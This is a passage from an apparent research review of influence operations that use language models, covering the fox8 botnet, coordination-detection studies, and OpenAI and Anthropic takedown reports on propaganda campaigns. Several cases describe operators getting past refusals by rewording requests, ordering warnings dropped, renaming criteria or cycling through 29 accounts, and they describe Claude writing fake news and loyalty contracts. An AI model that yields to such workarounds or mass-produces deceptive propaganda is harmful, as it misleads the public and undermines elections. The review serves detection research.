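The entry on hashtags was a conjecture by Pacheco and colleagues, who in 2020 were already considering campaigns that might use GPT-2 to paraphrase their posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) gives some support to the entry on meaning. It planted AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data, and searching by meaning found the busy ones but not the quiet ones.

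Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe the first well-documented case of a network with AI-written posts. Twitter users had been noticing stray ChatGPT refusals, so Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts belonged to ordinary people quoting the chatbot. Of 100 accounts checked by hand, 76 were probably human. But some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer collected every account in the search results that linked to any of the three, which gave them a network of 1,140 accounts. They named it fox8 after one of the sites, fox8.news. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so fox8 was closer to commercial spam than to political propaganda.

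Botometer rated nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human. They used stolen selfies and shared a plausible mix of posts, replies and retweets, and many were more than seven years old. Yang and Menczer thought that even experts couldn't have identified them individually. They were much easier to spot as a group. Each followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real people vary widely. They were also roughly 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group of people who had also posted the giveaway phrase.

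Detecting machine-written text went less well. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's own detector gave to each account's tweets. On a test set with equal numbers of fox8 accounts and humans, these averages separated the two groups fairly well. But the cutoff from that test flagged 815 of 1,986 random English-language accounts, and when Yang and Menczer checked the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Short tweets caused many of the errors, since even "amen" scored above the cutoff.

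Researchers found Fox8 largely because it depended on a hosted model. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of a language model, and 81% of them were refusals to write something harmful. An uncensored model on the operator's own machine would have produced few of these. Yang and Menczer expected operators to move to open models without safeguards, or to filter out the telltale phrases. The three websites would have been there whichever model the operator used. All were registered on February 8 and 9, 2023, and they shared an internet address. Researchers still use the network as a test set, for example in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), which is a little worrying because its operator was so careless.

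### Coordination before the 2024 US election

Most research has looked at Twitter alone. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) collected about 6 million posts from X, 4.3 million from Telegram and 46,000 from Facebook, all about the US presidential election and from May and June 2024. They looked for accounts that shared the same links, including across platforms, and for accounts on the same platform that posted nearly the same text within a day.

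The researchers classed 764 accounts on X (0.43% of the total), 233 Telegram channels (1.49%) and 25 Facebook pages or groups (0.41%) as coordinated. The two tests picked out almost entirely different accounts. Both tests flagged only 1.3% of the coordinated channels on Telegram, and no coordinated page or group on Facebook. An investigator who looks for only one kind of trace will presumably miss many coordinated accounts.

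About 1% of the Telegram channels posted almost half of all the links to Russian state media, over 2,000 messages, and none of these channels belonged to a media organization. Cinus and colleagues see this as a sign of possible foreign interference. That is plausible, but they had no evidence about who ran the channels, and people who sincerely like Russian television would also share its videos. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024), a companion study of X, gives stronger grounds to suspect another network, which promoted right-leaning stories with repetitive messages, AI-generated images and fake or copied websites.

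The Facebook result was a false alarm. All 16 accounts that the text test picked out belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media company that openly runs several pages and posts the same material on them, so the accounts were coordinated but not inauthentic.

Legitimate coordination may well be the more common kind. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied Pacheco's method to 4.5 million tweets from the first months of the war, using five traces and keeping only the most similar 0.001% of pairs. This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. Most of the groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Elmas and colleagues checked the claims in 191 widely amplified posts and found 12 misleading, all from three of the groups. The groups mostly just retweeted the same accounts or pasted the same text, and the accounts they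 promoted generally got little engagement from anyone else.

Campaigns by sincere activists and by paid impostors can thus produce the same network. To tell them apart, investigators need to know whether the people behind the accounts are who they claim to be, which public posts often don't reveal.

### Testing methods on campaigns already caught

To measure how well a method works, researchers need campaigns whose members they already know, and they usually get these from platform takedowns. Between 2018 and 2021, Twitter released the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in influence operations. In 2025, Ozgur Can Seckin and colleagues assembled 26 labeled datasets that include both accounts tied to an operation and ordinary accounts that posted on the same topics at the same time. Silva, Iannucci and their colleagues all used this collection.

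Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by suspicion in nine of the datasets, with uneven results. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best version averaged about 0.75. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation and very good on the Cuban one, but it scored 0.34 on one Iranian operation, meaning it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. These figures leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. In another Iranian operation, only 227 of the 2,519 campaign accounts were active enough to include.

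Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, looked for unusual accounts instead of similar pairs, because they doubt that members of an operation always act alike. They trained a model on everyone's posting times to learn the typical rhythm, then scored each account by how improbable its own rhythm was. Since campaign accounts are usually a small minority, most of the unusual rhythms should be theirs. They then gave each account's timeline to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, asked it five times whether the account belonged to an influence operation, and used the average answer to adjust the score.

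Liu and colleagues' full system, which uses both posting times and a language model, had an average AUC of 0.88 on five datasets containing 7,466 campaign accounts and 59,574 ordinary ones. They also report average precision, which depends on how many of the highest-ranked accounts are really campaign accounts and is a more demanding measure when these are rare. The full system scored 0.72 on this measure, compared with 0.65 for posting times alone, 0.29 for the language model alone and 0.23 for random guessing. The language model was therefore a poor detector by itself but improved the result a little when combined with posting times. Most of the performance came from timing, which doesn't depend on how the posts are worded.

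However, the timing result is open to doubt because the model may partly be detecting how the researchers collected the data. The collection contains the complete history of each campaign account but at most 100 posts per ordinary account for each day the operation was active. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by also limiting campaign accounts to 100 posts a day, but the campaign accounts in their data still have about 410 posts each and the ordinary ones about 65. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a similar problem. They tried four definitions of chance, and the crudest, which ignore even the fact that people sleep at night, were the best at recovering the known operations. They suggest that the comparison accounts may be unrepresentative, or that Twitter may have caught mainly campaigns that made no effort to post like ordinary people.

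The second explanation points to a more general problem, which is that a takedown dataset contains only campaigns that a platform caught. A method that scores well can find the kinds of campaigns platforms already find, but it could still miss every campaign that Twitter missed. Some accounts labeled as ordinary may also belong to an undetected operation, and a method would lose points for finding them. The campaigns also predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence of how these methods would perform on a network whose posts all came from a language model, self-hosted or otherwise.

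Scores on these datasets also make the methods look more reliable than they would be on a real platform, where campaign accounts are much rarer. Campaign accounts make up almost half of one of Liu's five datasets. If there were 1,000 campaign accounts among a million, a method that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 800 campaign accounts and 9,990 others. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

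Even a tight cluster is weak evidence that its accounts belong to an influence operation. Iannucci and colleagues found that their algorithms returned an unusually dense group in almost every dataset and for almost every kind of behavior, whether or not the group was the operation. When they combined all seven kinds of behavior, the typical share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they defined chance. They also cite Valeria Pantè and colleagues, who reexamined earlier claims that several governments' operations had coordinated with each other and found no statistical evidence for this once they included ordinary accounts for comparison.

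### What platforms see from inside

Platforms can use the same method with much better traces. Instead of links, the table's columns can be phones, browser cookies, internet addresses, recovery emails or payment cards, which outsiders cannot see. Few accounts share any one of these, so each gets a high weight. If two accounts out of a million have used the same phone, the formula from the example gives that phone a weight of 13.1, compared with 1.1 for a link that half of all users have shared.

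Registration and payment records can also help show whether an account is authentic, which public behavior mostly can't settle. If an account claims to belong to a mother in Ohio but someone in another country created it, along with 40 others in the same hour, investigators don't need to analyze its opinions. Suspicious records sometimes have innocent explanations. People in a university dormitory or an internet café may share an IP address, and a marketing agency may legitimately run dozens of accounts from one office. Operators can also disguise their location.

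The public learns about this evidence mainly through takedown reports. Meta's are the most detailed, describing how each network worked, where it came from and whom it targeted. Google's Threat Analysis Group has for years published a bulletin that lists the YouTube channels and other accounts it has closed, usually with a sentence on their language and subject. TikTok's reports on covert influence operations have given the number of accounts and followers for each network, and the countries where TikTok believes the network operated and had its audience.

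These reports are good evidence that particular campaigns existed, but outsiders mostly can't check the reasoning, because the companies withhold device and payment records to protect privacy and avoid teaching operators what to hide. The number of takedowns also doesn't show how many campaigns there are, since a rise might mean more campaigns, better detection or a larger team. Twitter's past releases were more useful to researchers because they included the posts themselves. Silva and colleagues say the lack of such data is now holding the field back. It is also why researchers publishing in October 2026 still tested their methods on operations Twitter had exposed by 2021.

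## What AI companies report about campaigns on their own services

AI companies publish some of what they learn about influence operations among their own users, and their cases are far more recent than Twitter's. OpenAI began publishing in early 2024 and Anthropic in March 2025. A provider may see a campaign while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material, before they have posted anything. It has no special access to what happens after that, so Anthropic relies on public research and data from other companies to learn how far the material spread.

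Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026, and OpenAI described another nine in four reports between February and October. The operators in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. That fits the argument that propaganda doesn't require the best model available.

### Campaigns for paying clients

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites that posed as local newsrooms. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real journalism for others, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences. The prompts specified the layout, length and number of links, so software could publish the results directly. The network put out at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had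 a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments.

The agency left traces that an outsider could have noticed, whichever model wrote the articles. It registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites on shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect them. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic rated the network Category Two because the company found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic couldn't identify the customers, though most of the 318 articles about Congo supported the Congolese government.

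BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude more for programming than for writing. It built and sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's posts would get, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Claude also rewrote articles for a fake news site and worked on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician.

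Claude refused several of the Turkish company's requests, in one case after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation, but the operators toned down their wording and carried on. Anthropic's detection systems caught the account, and Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two. The Turkish company's dashboards showed millions of views for one official, but those figures came from its own software. Building a system like this is much harder than writing posts, so using a weaker open model for it might put an operator at a disadvantage.

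Smaller businesses do simpler work. A Kenyan marketer gave Claude talking points and hashtags and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price increase. The marketer used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One and found no sign that it had influenced anyone outside a circle of fake accounts and local influencers.

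The most successful campaign of this type in the companies' reports was Iranian. OpenAI calls it Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. OpenAI thought it resembled a business working for hire but couldn't identify who ran it. The operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the US-Iran war to real publications. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft the pitches and write batches of social media comments. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which, Antoniuk reports, had nearly two million Facebook followers. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Four.

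Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would accept. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the quality of the text made a difference. But one of the invented authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US site, where anyone can publish without an editor's prior approval.

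### Campaigns by and for governments

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that read like the work of a local journalist.

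Claude also handled much of the station's personnel work. It wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", drew up criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and then recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner and rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it.

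Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users produced material for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One RT employee used Claude to write screen captions, voiceovers and headlines, at least some of which went on air. That is open advocacy, but other users hid where their material came from. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova placed the same story in several Russian and Moldovan outlets so that it seemed independently confirmed. The same person spread defamatory falsehoods about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In one of the Russian cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic's own systems detected the four accounts. Anthropic didn't rate their reach, but one Telegram post that it matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views.

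The Russians behind the Dark Clark campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. The campaign is named after Mia Clark, an invented woman whom they presented as the head of their front research center. They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The clip circulated during protests in May 2026, and the government had to deny the claim.

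Dark Clark's top rating depended on an episode in Peru. The operators reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority there and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news site reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. According to Huo, generating fake material with AI was a minority of the operators' work. OpenAI didn't name the organization responsible, but it noticed that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business, far more often than about any other Russian organization. Anthropic linked the operator in Bangui to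 the same group.

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 were much less successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one of them to a social media team that probably worked at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and create comic strips blaming data centers for rising electricity bills. The other group made cartoons about US tariffs, telling ChatGPT to show Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. When someone asked it to design a system for monitoring "key persons" online, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement.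 The report doesn't explain how OpenAI discovered either group.

### What the companies learn from prompts

Outside tips led Anthropic to two of its nine cases, the radio station and the Kenyan marketer. It found the other seven through its own systems and investigations. The operators in those seven cases would have avoided this detection by running a model privately, although some, like the French agency, also left public traces.

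Prompts are especially useful for attribution, because operators tell a chatbot things they would never post. Users at three Iranian state propaganda institutions reached Claude through virtual private networks and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly mentioned their employers and jobs, and some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Another user had Claude follow a standing file of instructions for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and the file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. The users behind Dark Clark discussed wages, hiring and firing, which persuaded OpenAI that they controlled the research center rather than worked for it.

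Fact-checkers had already found some of Dark Clark's stories. In March 2026 Lupa Media reported on a false TikTok video that accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The fact-checkers had not connected the stories to Russia, a link that Huo reports came from OpenAI's investigation.

Prompts are not always easy to interpret, however. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. Operators can also rewrite a model's output before publishing it, so that the published text no longer matches the provider's logs. In a case linked to IUVM, a pro-Iranian propaganda network that Reuters exposed in 2018, OpenAI found articles online that differed from what its model had written. It used a model to compare their meaning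 and concluded, from a statistical match alone, that the published versions were very probably rewrites.

### After a refusal or a ban

If operators move to self-hosted models when companies block them, cases where a company kept tracking a blocked campaign should show some sign of it.

The best example is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Late that month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for the hashtag named in the report and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site, attached to memes that its models did not appear to have made. Hardly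 anyone had seen them. The campaign's most popular YouTube video had four views, and its top meme on Pixiv had 108.

The user's other reports described a much larger program of "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 staff in one province alone. According to these reports, the staff used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly with models installed on their own machines. One report listed the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among the tools that teams in the province had tried. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If it is true, a member of a large state program with self-hosted models still used ChatGPT for planning and editing.

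The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. So access to self-hosted models evidently didn't guarantee an audience, though the reports don't show which posts those models wrote. OpenAI learned about the models only because someone pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

A ban doesn't necessarily stop operators from using a hosted service either. An operator in rural Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts to support the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator went through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 114 items per account. In the earlier cost example,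 a hosted model became more expensive than writing by hand if the provider banned an account every 38 drafts. This comparison is rough because a headline takes less work than a post, a full story takes more, and the operator may have abandoned some accounts before anyone banned them. Still, new accounts were apparently cheap enough for the operator to keep opening them, and Anthropic expects the operator to come back.

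Stop News, a Russian campaign that probably belonged to a marketing company, resumed after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new ChatGPT accounts used to write for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain. The operators made far fewer images than before, and VIGINUM, the French agency, also saw AI-generated images decline sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their findings. Short videos partly replaced the images. The operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, divide it into two-sentence pieces and write a video prompt for each, apparently to paste into another company's tool. An AI-generated newsreader also presented stories on TikTok and YouTube. OpenAI could not tell which models had made any of the videos.

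This looks like partial displacement, since the operators went elsewhere for video but returned to OpenAI for text. They may also have gone elsewhere simply because they wanted video, as many campaigns divide work among models even when no one has banned them. The Bangladeshi operator needed another company's model to turn Claude's prompts into pictures, and a Russian who wrote articles about Africa with ChatGPT used Google's Gemini for some images.

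The Kenyan marketer may have moved between hosted models. Anthropic found the marketer's account after OpenAI passed on a tip about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. The order of events isn't clear, so the marketer may have been using both services all along.

The companies' cases give little support to the prediction that blocked operators switch to running models on their own machines. The operators mostly reworded their requests, opened more accounts or used several hosted services. The June campaigns fit the prediction especially poorly, because their Chinese operators could have downloaded capable Chinese models but used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't determine why, though convenience is a plausible reason.

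But the companies see only their own customers, so these cases leave out most operators who moved entirely to self-hosted models.

### Which campaigns found an audience

OpenAI and Anthropic rated most of their 2026 cases on the Breakout Scale, and the table groups them by rating. Four of these cases have not been described so far. "No Bell" was a Russian operation that placed articles in African news outlets under the name of an invented academic. "Trolling Stone" was a campaign defending a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina. "Fish Food" supplied text to the pro-Russian Rybar network. The fourth was a campaign by supporters of the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK.

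| Category | Campaigns | Where people saw the material |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Dark Clark | News reports, official denials, a politician's response |
| Four | Bogus Bylines, Central African radio, No Bell, Trolling Stone | Independent news sites, or FM radio and local news outlets |
| Three | Burke Institute, Fish Food, Iranian state institutions, the Emirati campaign, the Bangladeshi network | Several social media or messaging platforms |
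| Two | LKM's news sites, the Malaysian platform, the MEK campaign | The operators' own sites, channels and accounts |
| One | The Chinese campaigns on US technology policy, the Kenyan marketer | Mostly fake accounts on X |

The campaigns in Categories Four and Five all got their material into news outlets. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine news sites published some of its articles. The French agency, which published thousands of articles on sites it had built, reached only Category Two.

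Fish Food provides something close to an experiment. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The tweets differed in wording, and this was only one batch, but the accounts' followings probably explain most of the gap in views. This weakens the prediction that self-hosting a model will increase a campaign's reach by improving its text, because a downloaded model doesn't supply followers.

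The ratings are approximate. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add the content without permission. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Two. Anthropic put the Central African station in Category Four but the MEK campaign in Category Two, though the MEK campaign also drew on the group's own television and radio outlets. The difference may be that independent outlets in the Central African Republic repeated the station's material.

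Anthropic also seems unsure about its Emirati case. The user wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the Emirates. Anthropic lists testimony delivered at a live session among its general findings, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. It rated the case Category Three. A higher rating would have required evidence of public attention or an effect on policy.

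### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Outsiders can check the public side of a case. After OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) contacted people the institute listed as experts, and one hadn't known the site was using her name. Others on the list had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that at least three of its current or former experts were on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank. These checks support OpenAI's conclusion that the institute was a sham, but they don't independently establish that Russians ran it. That claim depends heavily on OpenAI's private records.

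Some of what the companies report is also only what operators told their bosses. A provider's logs are excellent evidence that someone made a claim, but weaker evidence that the claim is true. According to OpenAI, the Dark Clark team took credit for events it hadn't caused. The Chinese user's claims about staff, tactics and local models may be exaggerated for similar reasons, although OpenAI found websites, memes and fake accounts that matched several of them.

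The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. The reports are therefore useful for learning what is possible, but they are not evidence of how common each kind of campaign is or what share of operators use Claude rather than an open model.

Both companies also have commercial reasons to present the cases this way. They sell hosted models, so cases in which a model refuses and an investigator steps in help their sales pitch against open-weight competitors. OpenAI's emphasis on Chinese open-weight models may therefore deserve some caution, although OpenAI has released open-weight models of its own. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the June cases, because it depends on new data centers and was publishing evidence of foreign interference in a debate over whether to build them. One group of accounts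 in the network had also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI did state that the public's concerns about data centers were genuine and that the campaign had no measurable effect on opinion.

However, the reports include many details embarrassing to the companies that a purely promotional document would have left out. For example, Claude wrote loyalty contracts for a propaganda station and hundreds of false stories for a program with "fake news" in its name.

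For CopyCop, which runs its own models, investigators had to work from the outside.

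## Campaigns that ran on self-hosted models

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that the American security company Recorded Future named in 2024. The sites belong to a wider Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, which also stages videos with false witnesses and spreads them through friendly influencers. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably. Storm-1516 has been active since at least August 2023, according to VIGINUM.

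Investigators most often link the websites to John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. The European Union sanctioned him in December 2025. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) cites reports that he receives support and direction from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dougan denies this.

### The commercial phase

In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the documents, by mid-2023 Dougan was using AI to translate Russian articles into English for DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site. The articles were critical of NATO and the US government. Dougan called the quality "superlative". Researchers have since used the site to study what AI does for propaganda.

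Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of twelve sites that had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DC Weekly's. Software uploaded new articles every hour, evidently without anyone reading them first. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained the prompt telling a model to rewrite a French news story from a conservative stance, against Emmanuel Macron's policies and "in favor of working-class French citizens". Another article contained a note that Trump and Russia should be portrayed positively and Democrats and big corporations negatively.

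Recorded Future judged from such leftover phrasing that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models. The phrasing alone doesn't prove this, because some open models have learned ChatGPT's stock phrases from its output. But the documents also describe the sites as depending on Western AI systems.

Even in this phase, the investigations that exposed CopyCop did not begin with an AI company's logs. Researchers at Clemson University traced DC Weekly's internet address to other domains linked to Dougan. Recorded Future found more sites because they shared security certificates and used the same traffic counter, which had numbered the sites from 1 to 12. Some image files had Russian names copied from headlines on the news site Gazeta.ru.

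Recorded Future published its findings on May 9, 2024. Over the next three days, the operators registered nearly all of 120 new sites, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They moved to servers in the US and dropped the traffic counter, giving up their own readership statistics. They also left fewer traces of AI and invented over 1,000 journalists. Recorded Future still found the new sites through their registration patterns and image files that several sites had reused.

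### Military intelligence pays for a server

In spring 2024, according to documents the Post reviewed, some of Dougan's sites began to have trouble reaching Western AI systems. The Chicago Chronicle, one of his fake newspapers, also lost its domain. Dougan asked Valery Korovin for money to build a server that would generate its own AI content. Korovin was head of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin. Some of the payments Dougan received from a GRU officer came after the trouble started, and the server was running by that summer.

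The US government gave a similar account in December 2024, when it sanctioned Korovin and the institute. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* states that the GRU paid to build and maintain the server and at least 100 websites, and helped pay the rent for the apartment that housed the server. It does not name Dougan or any language model.

This is the best-documented case of operators moving to their own machines after losing access to hosted models, as the cost argument predicts. It isn't a clean test of that argument, though. The documents don't establish whether an AI company banned the operators or merely blocked Russian users. The Treasury gives a different reason for the server, that foreign web hosts would have blocked the operation. Dougan also seems to like running his own services. Before the server existed, he was linked to a private video platform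 and to a forum advertised as immune to US subpoenas. An intelligence agency also covered the costs, so the case is weak evidence about operators who have to pay for themselves.

The server may not have increased the network's reach much. In a count that began in September 2023, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation, found 37.7 million views of the network's material by May 2024 and 64 million by October. If both figures are running totals, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterward, a small rise for the last months of a US presidential campaign, although the Post described the growth as dramatic. While the network still relied on other companies' models, several senior Republicans cited one of its false stories, about Volodymyr Zelensky buying yachts with American aid, as a reason to stop funding Ukraine.

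### Three hundred websites and what they are for

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 sites that the network had created in 2025 as of September. They include 94 aimed at Germany's February election, at least 141 posing as French media, and 35 American sites registered on a single day. A fictional fact-checking organization called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. Language models make this kind of expansion easy, whereas hiring human writers would have been expensive.

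The language model mostly supplies the filler that makes a fake newspaper look real. On the American sites, this is rewritten national and international news, much of it about Russia and Ukraine, along with entertainment, lifestyle and technology stories. By September 2025, only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's own fabrications or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. The network takes more care over the stories meant to cause damage. One site posted a video in which a supposed Mexican cartel member claimed to be buying American weapons from Ukraine, and another cited a forged letter on Ukrainian presidential stationery. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that hardly anyone shared the AI-written articles, while known Russian networks kept promoting the hand-made stories.

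Recorded Future routinely rates the network's stories in Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale, and has rated at least one in Category Five. Those ratings are higher than those of most campaigns OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed, but the videos and influencers seem to be the reason.

The operation has continued in 2026. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of the year, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a NewsGuard count of 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025, which drew 274 million views. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes a fake BBC report that connected Zelensky to a stolen Cézanne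 painting.

The operation also interfered in Armenia's elections, as described in *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) identifies four falsehoods the operation spread about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania between July 30 and August 17, some using clones of real news outlets' websites.

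The public evidence about the network's language model comes from articles published up to December 2025, so it may not describe what the operators use now.

### The evidence for Llama 3

Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that CopyCop was very likely running uncensored versions of Llama 3, a family of open-weight models Meta released in 2024, on its own machines. The evidence that the operators host a model themselves is much stronger than the evidence that the model is Llama 3.

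In 2025, the network's articles still contained stray messages from a model. One, on a fake American news site, was a notice that the model could not visit external websites, and another was a request for clarification. These messages show that a language model wrote the articles, but not that it was self-hosted, since a hosted model can produce them too.

In March 2025 a login page for Open WebUI, a free program that provides a chat window for language models, appeared on a domain that Recorded Future ties to Dougan. The domain was linked to a Russian server that also hosted CopyCop sites. People often use Open WebUI with models on their own machines, but it can also connect to remotely hosted ones.

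Footage from an interview Dougan gave to French television in June 2025 showed a script with a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama is a program for running open-weight models locally. The footage is good evidence of self-hosting, although Dougan chose what to show. Ollama can run models from many developers, so the function name alone doesn't identify the model.

Dougan's own statements are the only evidence that names Llama. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. He had little reason to invent that detail, but he isn't a reliable witness. In March 2024 he said he owned several of the sites, but in October he told the Post he was not behind them.

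| Evidence | That CopyCop hosts its own model | That the model is Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stray model messages | Weak | Weak |
| Open WebUI login page | Moderate | None |
| Ollama script on television | Strong | None |
| Dougan's statements | Moderate | Moderate |
| Intelligence documents and US sanctions | Strong | None |

Recorded Future presents its findings as corroborating the Post's, but the Post's article doesn't name a model either. It supports the private server only.

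### A mismatch in the version numbers

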